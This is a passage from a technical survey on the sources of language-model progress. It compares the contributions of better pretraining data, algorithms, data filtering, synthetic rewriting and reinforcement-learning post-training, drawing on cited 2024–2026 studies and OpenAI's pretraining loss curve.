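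Ho takes two explanations seriously, better data and the possibility that some methods give larger gains at larger scale. To support the data explanation, Ho cites Millidge's argument, the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute. That is roughly a 33-fold gain, but it excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

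Ho also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this more easily than methods that help only as compute grows. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic text and still found very fast progress, so Ho was not convinced that either explanation accounts for the measured rate of progress.

### Old and new recipes on old and new corpora

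A year after Millidge's proposal, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran a similar experiment, described in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and other settings) and a public corpus from that year. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and the corpora from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model. They then trained models with different combinations of recipe and corpus, at several compute budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

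They could not fairly compare these models by loss, because a model best predicts text that resembles its training corpus. They compared scores on OLMES, a suite of ten relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the change in corpus from 2019 to 2025 improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and the change in recipe improved it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

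Patel and Han also checked whether new corpora help only in combination with new recipes. They fitted a linear model in which the two effects simply add:

score(r, d) ≈ μ + a_r + b_d

Here μ is a baseline, a_r is the effect of recipe r, and b_d is the effect of corpus d. If this formula held exactly, a corpus that added three points under the GPT-2 recipe would add three points under every other recipe too. The formula explained 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes random noise and any interaction between recipe and corpus, so interactions account for at most a small share of the variance at this scale.

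An earlier rough calculation gave a similar split. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a factor of about 600. The post attributes a factor of 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to making the software run efficiently on particular chips. These four factors are guesses, since only the total was measured.

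### How far the result carries

The largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute behind the larger Olmo 3 model. At the Chinchilla ratio, that is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on just under 6 billion tokens of text. Even OpenWebText, the 2019 corpus, is larger than that, so the 12-fold gain would come from better text, not from the enormous growth in the amount of text. A run the length of Olmo 3's pretraining would have to go through OpenWebText more than 600 times, and the old corpus would probably fall much further behind.

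Patel and Han suspect that another effect works in the opposite direction, because large models may have enough capacity to benefit from text that a strict filter would discard. Their experiment can't show which of these effects is stronger at the scale of a commercial model.

The choice of tests also favours data. The makers of recent corpora often chose their filters by training small models and comparing scores on benchmarks much like those in OLMES. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a filter can raise such scores without improving the model's predictions of the trusted set. Some of the 12-fold gain may therefore reflect a closer match between corpus and test. Such a match could still count as better data under Millidge's definition, which judges data by its closeness to the tasks that matter, but ten easy multiple-choice tests cover few of the tasks people now use models for.

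Patel and Han warn against dismissing model research, which they think contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, the corrections to the parameters can explode or vanish, chips run out of memory, and training becomes too slow to finish. Researchers responded with more stable network designs, mixtures of experts, and FlashAttention, which computes part of the network with far less memory traffic. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures little of the benefit of solving problems that appear only in much larger runs. If the 2019 recipe would break down at 10²⁵ FLOP, no amount of extra compute would let it match the new one, and the usual definition of a compute-efficiency gain no longer applies.

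The total gain at this scale is also modest. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year, far below Ho's guess of 10 times a year. Part of the difference comes from post-training, including reinforcement learning, which the experiment leaves out. The rest could be because improvements help more at larger scale, or because the faster estimates are wrong.

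The experiment also provides little evidence about future gains, because Patel and Han did not study whether synthetic text can extend a corpus without harming the model. If synthetic text can't do this, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, since there is a limit to how much curation can improve a fixed stock of human writing.

### Gains that grow with scale

The main rival explanation is that most of the progress comes from a few changes in method that become more valuable as compute grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts might improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 at 10²⁵. A developer who adopted this design early and then kept buying chips would see efficiency improve every year without inventing anything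 else.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that total efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of 230 language models.

The team first changed one component of a small model at a time, including the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the changes reduced that compute by less than a factor of 2. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total reduction by a factor of 21.7, but combining the improvements in one model gave a factor of 7.9.

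Next they trained models of different sizes to see whether any gains grew with model size. Most did not, and the exception was the gain from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

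A second gain came from replacing Kaplan's division of compute between parameters and tokens with Chinchilla's. The two policies are about equally efficient in small runs and drift apart in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published formulas. They then extrapolated all the gains to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the explained gain |
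|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes whose gain does not grow with scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| **All together** | **about 3,360** | **100%** |

The first two changes account for 88% of the explained gain on the logarithmic scale, a figure unrelated to the 88% in Patel and Han's experiment. On this account, the measured rate of progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Suppose developers build ever larger mixtures of experts, with a constant twofold efficiency gain over an ordinary Transformer, and discover nothing new. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

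The extrapolation goes far beyond the scale of the experiments. The team's Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that its LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the training runs in question. A small error in the measured slope would therefore change the figure of 352 considerably. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the explained gain.

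The team also did not test some recent methods. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on the debate, lists examples from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, such as very fine-grained mixtures of experts, a compressed form of attention, and a new optimiser that kept training stable over 15.5 trillion tokens. The objection also applies to Patel and Han, whose newest recipe, OLMo 2, uses none of these. Both experiments may therefore underestimate how much model research contributes to progress.

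### What is left for data

The explained gain of 3,360 falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues name data selection as one possible cause of this gap, alongside better tokenisers, errors in their extrapolation and many small innovations. They ran no experiments on datasets. From earlier work they estimated a gain from data of up to 3, but they judged the figure highly uncertain and left it out of the total. The gap therefore does not show that data contributed at most a factor of 6.5 over eleven years, or that it contributed much less than changes in method.

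A co-author of the paper addressed this point in an online discussion of an earlier version, in which the gap was only about 3. The co-author wrote that the team does not claim that data must fill the gap, and certainly not that data explains improvements in capability more broadly. The co-author also stressed that the paper measures efficiency by loss, whose relation to performance on real tasks is poorly understood.

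The estimate of 22,000 is itself uncertain. Ho concedes that it rests on the false assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods and data at any one time. Parker Whitfill argues in a critique that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Because the total is so uncertain, the leftover factor of 6.5 is very weak evidence about the role of data.

The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Patel and Han's earliest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, so their comparison excludes the largest item in Gundlach and colleagues' table, the move to the Transformer. The second-largest item matters little at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Both teams found that the other changes to the Transformer brought small gains. One can consistently believe that the Transformer was the most important advance since 2012 and that, among Transformers built since 2019, better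 text has saved more compute than better recipes have, at least in small runs.

The disagreement is about how to explain the rapid progress of large models after 2019. Some of it may come from the Transformer's growing advantage over a network no longer in use. That would reduce the unexplained progress, which Millidge attributes mostly to data. Measuring how much remains would require an experiment like Patel and Han's with far more compute and harder tests.

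### The sudden fall in pretraining loss in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity (loss) of the company's base models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that was kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. From the first of these models to the last, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

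Most of the improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

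OpenAI's chart and METR's fitted lines show loss by date, which isn't enough to tell whether data caused the acceleration. A jump in compute, a better architecture or a better corpus could each produce the same curve. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate models that improved because they were larger from those that used compute more efficiently. One reason to suspect that data contributed is that the test set consists of code, so a developer can lower the loss by training on more or better code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as the kind of unexciting decision that may still bring gains.

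gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw writes, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. By then it also had much more computing power than its earlier runs had used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account the improvements arrived in a burst although researchers had made them gradually, and some of those improvements could well have been to the corpus.

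The flat stretch before the drop is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and infers that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. That would count against the view that better pretraining data drove progress in those years. However, the newer base models may have reached the same loss with much less compute, which the chart would not show. A corpus can also improve a model's science and mathematics without making it better at predicting OpenAI's code.

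Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens make the model predict more text at each step, which raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the early curve looks flatter than it should. The test set is also small, though Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement.

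Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Two companies have now shown that their base models keep getting better at predicting text. Outsiders would need the training compute and data mixture behind each point on the curves to work out how much of this improvement comes from data.

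## The case that more compute makes filtering unnecessary

A better corpus saves compute, so it is most useful to developers who have little. A developer with plenty may run short of text instead, because every filter discards pages that a larger model could have learned from. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) argues that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which argued that methods built on human expertise eventually lose to simple methods that make better use of compute.

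At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. The full set of DCLM filters reduces 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl to about 3.8 trillion, so the developer would need 5.3 passes through the filtered corpus. At 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio closer to current practice, the model would need 158 passes through the filtered corpus, but only 2.5 through the unfiltered one.

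### Repeating good text or adding worse text

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of repeating data in 400 training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For up to about four passes through the data, repeated text was almost as useful as new text. Each further pass helped less, until extra compute brought no benefit. By this measure, 5.3 passes waste little, but most of 158 passes would be useless. Adding code or loosening the filters eased the data shortage, though the team still recommended filtering noisy sources.

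If good text becomes less useful with repetition, how strict a filter should be depends on how long the developer will train. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) showed this for models that learn to match images with captions. The study started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps about a tenth of them. When the model trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, accuracy across 18 tasks was 7.5% higher with the filter than without it. Beyond about 450 million examples, by which point a model trained on the filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, the unfiltered collection gave better results.

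They described the error after n examples as

error = a × n^b + d

where a and d are constants and b is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. A more negative b means that the error falls faster. They assumed that repetition weakens b, halving it every τ passes:

b on pass k + 1 = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

The best tenth of the pairs had a b of −0.18, and the fourth-best tenth had −0.10. If τ were 4, the best tenth's b would weaken to −0.09 by its fifth pass, and the model would learn more from fresh pairs of lower quality. In the experiments, the fresh pairs became more useful at about that point. On one of the tests, the best policy was to keep the top 10% of pairs for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs.

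These thresholds don't carry over to text, because training on image-caption pairs compares each image with many captions, and developers often repeat such data 30 or 40 times. Goyal and colleagues studied only how far to loosen a filter for a given compute budget, while Mohri and colleagues tested whether a developer of language models should eventually drop the filter.

### Unfiltered text against five filters

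Most studies of filtering compare corpora at the same training cost. Mohri and colleagues instead compared the best result that each collection of text could give at any cost:

L*(T) = the lowest value of L(T, N, D) over all N and D

T is the collection of text and, as before, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In practice, the team increased N and D until the gains levelled off or it ran out of compute.

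Nobody could train repeatedly on all 240 trillion tokens, so the team drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens, which it calls pools. It trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. All were dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network. It then applied five filters to the smallest pool:

| Filter | What it removes | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
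|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with fewer than two uses of common English words such as "the" and "with" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier does not recognise as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Everything above, and more by similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
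| DCLM-Baseline | Also duplicates and pages that a quality classifier scores low | 2.1% | 14 million |

The main measure was average loss on three collections of mostly clean English text. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on the unfiltered pool showed no sign of overtaking the models trained with any of the first four filters in the table, even after 100 billion training tokens. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered pool overtook those trained with all five filters, and larger models did so earlier. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool. Scores on three multiple-choice tests were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

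The unfiltered pool was the worst choice at low compute but the best at high compute. It even beat the English filter on English text, although most of what that filter removes is in other languages.

The comparison with DCLM-Baseline looks unfair because its 14 million tokens are far too few for a model with a billion parameters. The team repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb rules had kept. This gave the strict filter an advantage it would not have in practice, but the unfiltered pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

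### Random strings and scrambled documents

To test how much junk a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added worthless text to the 670-million-token pool. One kind consisted of documents assembled at random from 10,000 invented "words" of three to eight random letters. The smallest model did worse when trained with these documents than without them, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

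The other kind consisted of real web pages, not already in the pool, with their words in random order. The team added this text in amounts up to eight times the size of the original pool. Every amount hurt the smallest model. But after about 11 billion training tokens, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the scrambled pages than without them at every amount except the largest, where its loss was still falling when training stopped.

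Scrambled pages can help because they still show which words occur together. A page about making tea contains "kettle", "boil" and "cup" even after scrambling, so the model learns that these words are related. The random strings contain no such information. They may also be easier for a small model to distinguish from ordinary text, since they look nothing like it.

The scrambled pages did some damage. At the first word of a document, a model has no evidence of whether the rest will be scrambled, so its prediction has to allow for both possibilities. When the team measured the loss on first tokens alone, the advantage of the scrambled pages disappeared. This matters little for long texts, but it shows that a model can ignore junk only if it can distinguish it from other text.

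### Why a large model can absorb junk

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large network can handle junk in parts that do not interfere with what it has learned from useful text. A small network has to use the same parts for both.

They prove a version of this for a very simple network, which multiplies its input by two matrices and passes everything through r channels in between. Each kind of text needs one channel, and the inputs of different kinds do not overlap, so the network can tell them apart. The lowest possible average error is then

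error = σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_ρ + noise

The σ values measure the strength of the ρ patterns in the data, in descending order, and patterns that occur more often are stronger. The noise is the part that no model could predict. A network with r channels learns the r strongest patterns and misses the rest. The sum adds up the squared strengths of the patterns it misses.

Suppose a corpus contains spam with a σ of 3 and recipes with a σ of 2. A network with one channel learns the spam, because that reduces the total error most, and its error on the recipes is 2² = 4. If a developer filters out the spam, the network uses its channel to learn the recipes instead. A network with two channels learns both, so filtering out the spam does not reduce its error on the recipes.

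The proof shows why junk stops doing harm, but not why it helps. It assumes unlimited examples of every pattern, whereas extra text is most valuable when examples are scarce. It also doesn't establish how large a real network must be for junk to become harmless. Allen-Zhu and Li, whose 2024 experiments Mohri and colleagues cite, found that junk greatly reduced how much knowledge a model could store. A developer without the compute for a much larger model would still lose that capacity.

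### From ten billion tokens to the whole web

Even the largest pool was 1/24,000 of the 240 trillion tokens the team drew it from. To see how the result changes with scale, Mohri and colleagues measured how long a model must train on a whole pool to beat the best result from training on only the part the RefinedWeb filter kept. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. By the usual formula, a pool 15 times larger needed about 150 times as much training compute. A model with 80 million parameters could beat the filtered result on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

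Larger pools therefore need larger models as well as longer training. The team extrapolated the crossing points in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the pool. Both put the crossover for the full 240 trillion tokens near 10³⁰ FLOP.

The crossover requires about 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining runs the team cites, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to a 2025 source. The team also cites a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, still a tenth of what the crossover requires. With four passes through the whole collection, 10³⁰ FLOP would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and go through the collection about 42 times.

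The team's two fitted lines match the measured crossing points closely, but the projection extends far beyond them. Training a 1-billion-parameter model for ten passes through 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a billionth of the projected figure. Some of the crossing points are also extrapolated, from runs that stopped too early to reach them. The projection covers only one filter, and a filter that was better or discarded less text would move the crossover to a higher compute level.

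The result is consistent with the twelvefold gain that Patel and Han attribute to better corpora, because their runs were too short to use up even the 2019 corpus. Mohri and colleagues agree that filtering remains important for developers who are short of compute, and their projection puts every developer today in that group.

### False statements and other limits

A model can learn that scrambled text is junk, but a clear, well-written page that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France looks just like a correct one. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong answer if it trains on enough such pages.

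They analyse this with a simple model of prediction, in which similar training examples vote on the answer. Let p be the share of those examples that are right, c the share of right examples that a filter keeps, and w the share of wrong ones that it keeps. The filter lowers the loss by

−ln(p + (1 − p) × w/c)

The filter helps only if it keeps a smaller share of wrong examples than of right ones. To estimate how common wrong examples are, the team searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and had a language model judge them. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it, so p, the share of right examples, was about 0.92. Even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.08. A filter that kept 4% of the wrong pages and 2% of the right ones, perhaps because the wrong ones were better written, would raise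 the loss by about 0.07.

The chosen subjects had rare keywords, which made the pages easy to find. Results could be very different for topics on which many people publish false claims, or for text that an attacker plants.

The experiments also leave out much of how developers train models today. The team did not test post-training or mixture-of-experts models, which may be less stable when the corpus contains junk. Its small random samples contained far fewer duplicates than a full crawl does. The team also gave every remaining page the same weight, but weighting pages by quality, as Held describes for Marin, could well beat both a strict filter and no filter.

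### How much human text is left

Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that the internet contains 200 to 500 trillion tokens of text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) cites the same researchers' forecast that developers will use up the available stock between 2026 and 2032. Marin's 18-trillion-token training run is less than a tenth of the lower estimate. But developers discard up to 99% of the text they collect, so they use up what passes their filters long before they exhaust the total supply.

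Better extraction can relieve much of this shortage. At 20 tokens per parameter, the trillion-parameter model in the example above would need only 1.2 passes over the 17.1-trillion-token dataset from Liang's *Generative Curation*. The dataset came from a cascade of small models that imitates a large one. Models with 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters trained on the cascade's output had 5.3% to 9.1% lower loss than the best result using the large model itself.

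### Rewriting the web

Many developers now have a model rewrite pages in a different form. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues argue that strict filters remove 90% of the text and leave too little for a 15-trillion-token training run, the length used for Llama 3.1. They combined several quality classifiers, relied less on hand-written rules, and added rewritten pages. According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, the dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic, and four times as much distinct human text as DCLM. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens using this dataset beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU, but by only 0.5 points on average across ten tests.

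The gains can be larger in mathematics and code, where programs and explanations on the web are often badly written. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a further 50 billion tokens. Code from their pipeline raised the model's score on the programming test HumanEval by 17 points more than a leading filtered code dataset did. Rewriting contributed more than any other step in the pipeline.

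A rewriter can also introduce errors. *RePro* reports that rewrites often drift from the meaning of the original page. It uses reinforcement learning to train a small rewriter, rewarding it for staying faithful to the source as well as for improving the text.

Rewriting also takes compute that the developer could have spent on training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include this cost in the budget:

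C = 6 × N × D + 4 × N_r × R × D

N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter, and R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites. The rewriter uses about 2N_r operations to read each token and another 2N_r to write its replacement. If the rewriter is as large as the model being trained, a rewritten token takes 67% more compute than an ordinary one. If a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter rewrites data for a 22-billion-parameter model, the increase is only about 5%.

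This is partly why the best share of rewrites grows with compute. For general web text, Roberts and colleagues estimated it at under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and 32% at 10²² FLOP. They checked the larger figure by training four models of the same size at 10²² FLOP, with 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewrites. The model with 32% had the lowest average loss, 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the one trained only on human text. The best share also depends on the subject. It reached 100% for mathematics and code, probably because the rewriting model had been trained on better material in those subjects than the web pages it was rewriting.

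The rewriter, a small open model called SmolLM2, had taken about ten times as much compute to train as the new model. Even so, the new model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, though the rewriter was slightly better on average, at 0.972. The rewriter's ability is therefore not a strict limit on the models that learn from it.

A leading developer may have no stronger model to do the rewriting. To test that case, the team limited itself to 5 billion tokens of human text and pretrained each rewriter on that text alone. It then taught the rewriter the task with 1,000 sample rewrites by a more capable model. The rewriter turned each page into a tutorial, a table, a list of questions and answers, or a mathematical explanation.

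Models trained on human text alone got worse after about three passes through it. Models that also trained on text rewritten by a model of their own size reached a lower loss, at every size up to 3 billion parameters. The best mixture contained more rewrites as compute increased. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for 3 passes through the human text to 71% with enough for 24. On question-answering tests, however, human text alone was better with enough compute for up to 6 passes.

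The rewrites in this experiment can have added very little knowledge beyond what was in the 5 billion tokens. They seem to help by presenting the same content in new forms, which teaches a model more than repeating identical pages. The gains were smaller when the team started from DCLM text, so good human text may benefit less from rewriting. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, also avoid using a stronger outside model. They teach a model how documents in a corpus relate to one another, then use it to write new ones.

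### Training on a model's own output

Some researchers worry about model collapse, a decline in quality when each generation of models trains on the output of the last. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model writes a thousand documents for its successor. Even if each new document has the correct one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning the disease, the chance that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the successor learns nothing about the disease and can't pass anything on. Over many generations, rare knowledge disappears and each model's mistakes accumulate. If the original human documents stay in the corpus, mentions of the disease never disappear completely.

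Several results suggest that a corpus should keep some human text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that purely synthetic text often gives worse results than a mix of synthetic and human text. Roberts and colleagues cite a study by Kang and colleagues of more than a thousand models, in which the best mixtures contained about 30% rewritten text and rewrites alone did worse than human text. Selection also matters, because models trained without it readily pick up the quirks and statistical oddities of the models that wrote their training text, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

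The experiments with same-size rewriters show that a model can learn more from rewrites of its own corpus than from repeating the corpus further. But they cover only one generation, and every rewrite starts from a human-written page, so they do not test what happens over many generations when each model learns from the output of the previous one.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Levine, 2026) describes a way to train models without human text or imitation of earlier models. One model writes short computer programs, and another learns to predict their output. The first earns a reward for programs whose output is at the limit of what the second can predict. The second gets steadily better at predicting human data as compute grows, though neither model trains on any. This is only a proof of concept, but it suggests that useful training data need not come from people.

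Synthetic text also complicates the case against filtering. Mohri and colleagues used a crawl from before 2023, and Roberts and colleagues removed later pages from their human text, so both studies largely avoided pages written by models. The share of such pages in Common Crawl is probably rising. A developer who used an unfiltered crawl today would train on a growing amount of model output without choosing it or knowing which models wrote it. Mohri and colleagues consider the effect an open question.

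Forethought expects data shortages to slow progress without stopping it. It points to 2025, when a limited supply of good internet text held back pretraining but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

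## The case that later training decides what a model can do

If reinforcement learning can keep models improving at the same pace when good text is scarce, the pretraining corpus may matter less than the training that follows it. Researchers disagree about whether this later training gives a model new abilities or only draws out the ones it already has.

The more common view is that the pretraining corpus sets the limit of what a model can do, and post-training determines how much of that potential users get. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives models abilities almost indiscriminately, and that post-training "simply elicits" them in a form people can use. The amounts of data make this plausible, since post-training datasets are far too small to teach chemistry, law and Python from scratch. In reinforcement learning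 (RL), a right-or-wrong score also carries at most one bit of information per answer, which is enough to favor some of the model's answers over others but hardly enough to teach it the boiling point of a compound.

### What later training adds

People who think later training decides what a model can do point first to the size of the gains it produces. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems. With no change to the pretraining corpus, the model's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3% on AIME, a hard American competition exam, and from 71.1% to 84.4% on MATH-500, an easier test.

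Nearly all the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one problem, and a program gives each a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

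RL also changes how long a model works on a problem. In the AIME experiment, the average answer grew from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens, so part of the gain came with more compute per answer. Tools extend a model's abilities further by letting it search the web or run programs to get facts and calculations that its corpus didn't supply. The experiments below test models without tools, so they don't measure this contribution.

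Commercial models provide less clear evidence. Post-training accounts for a growing share of their recent progress, but their base models have also improved, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Epoch AI notes that existing estimates of compute efficiency don't fully capture post-training, and that companies publish too little about how much compute they use for it to measure a trend. Patel and Han themselves write that the pace of pretraining progress is not the most important question for AI progress overall.

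### Counting attempts

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has some ability to solve it, but a test with one attempt per problem will usually miss this. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Since p is unknown, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k attempts would include a correct one:

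pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 are correct. There are 120 ways to choose 3 of the 10 attempts, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Putting p = 0.2 into the first formula gives 0.49, and this shortcut underestimates pass@3 on average.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves one problem on a two-problem test in 10% of attempts and the other in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but the RL-trained model's pass@k can never exceed 50%. The base model's pass@k overtakes it at 14 attempts per problem and reaches 93% at 100.

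### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on mathematics problems, and ran similar comparisons on programming and on questions about images, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

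The RL-trained models also solved few problems that their base models could not. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve almost every problem that its RL-trained version could. In a check of two of these problems, the base model assigned high probability to the RL-trained version's solutions. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

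One objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck. To test this, the team read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The base model solved 25 of these, and for 24 it produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a program must pass a series of tests.

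Distillation, by contrast, raised a model's pass@k above the base model's at every k when the model learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Later training can therefore extend what a model can do if it brings in text from outside. Yue and colleagues dispute that RL on the model's own answers does so. They tested six RL algorithms and got similar results, but left open whether much longer training would change them.

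Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested which tokens in a model's answers account for the gain from RL training. They let the base model write each solution and substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

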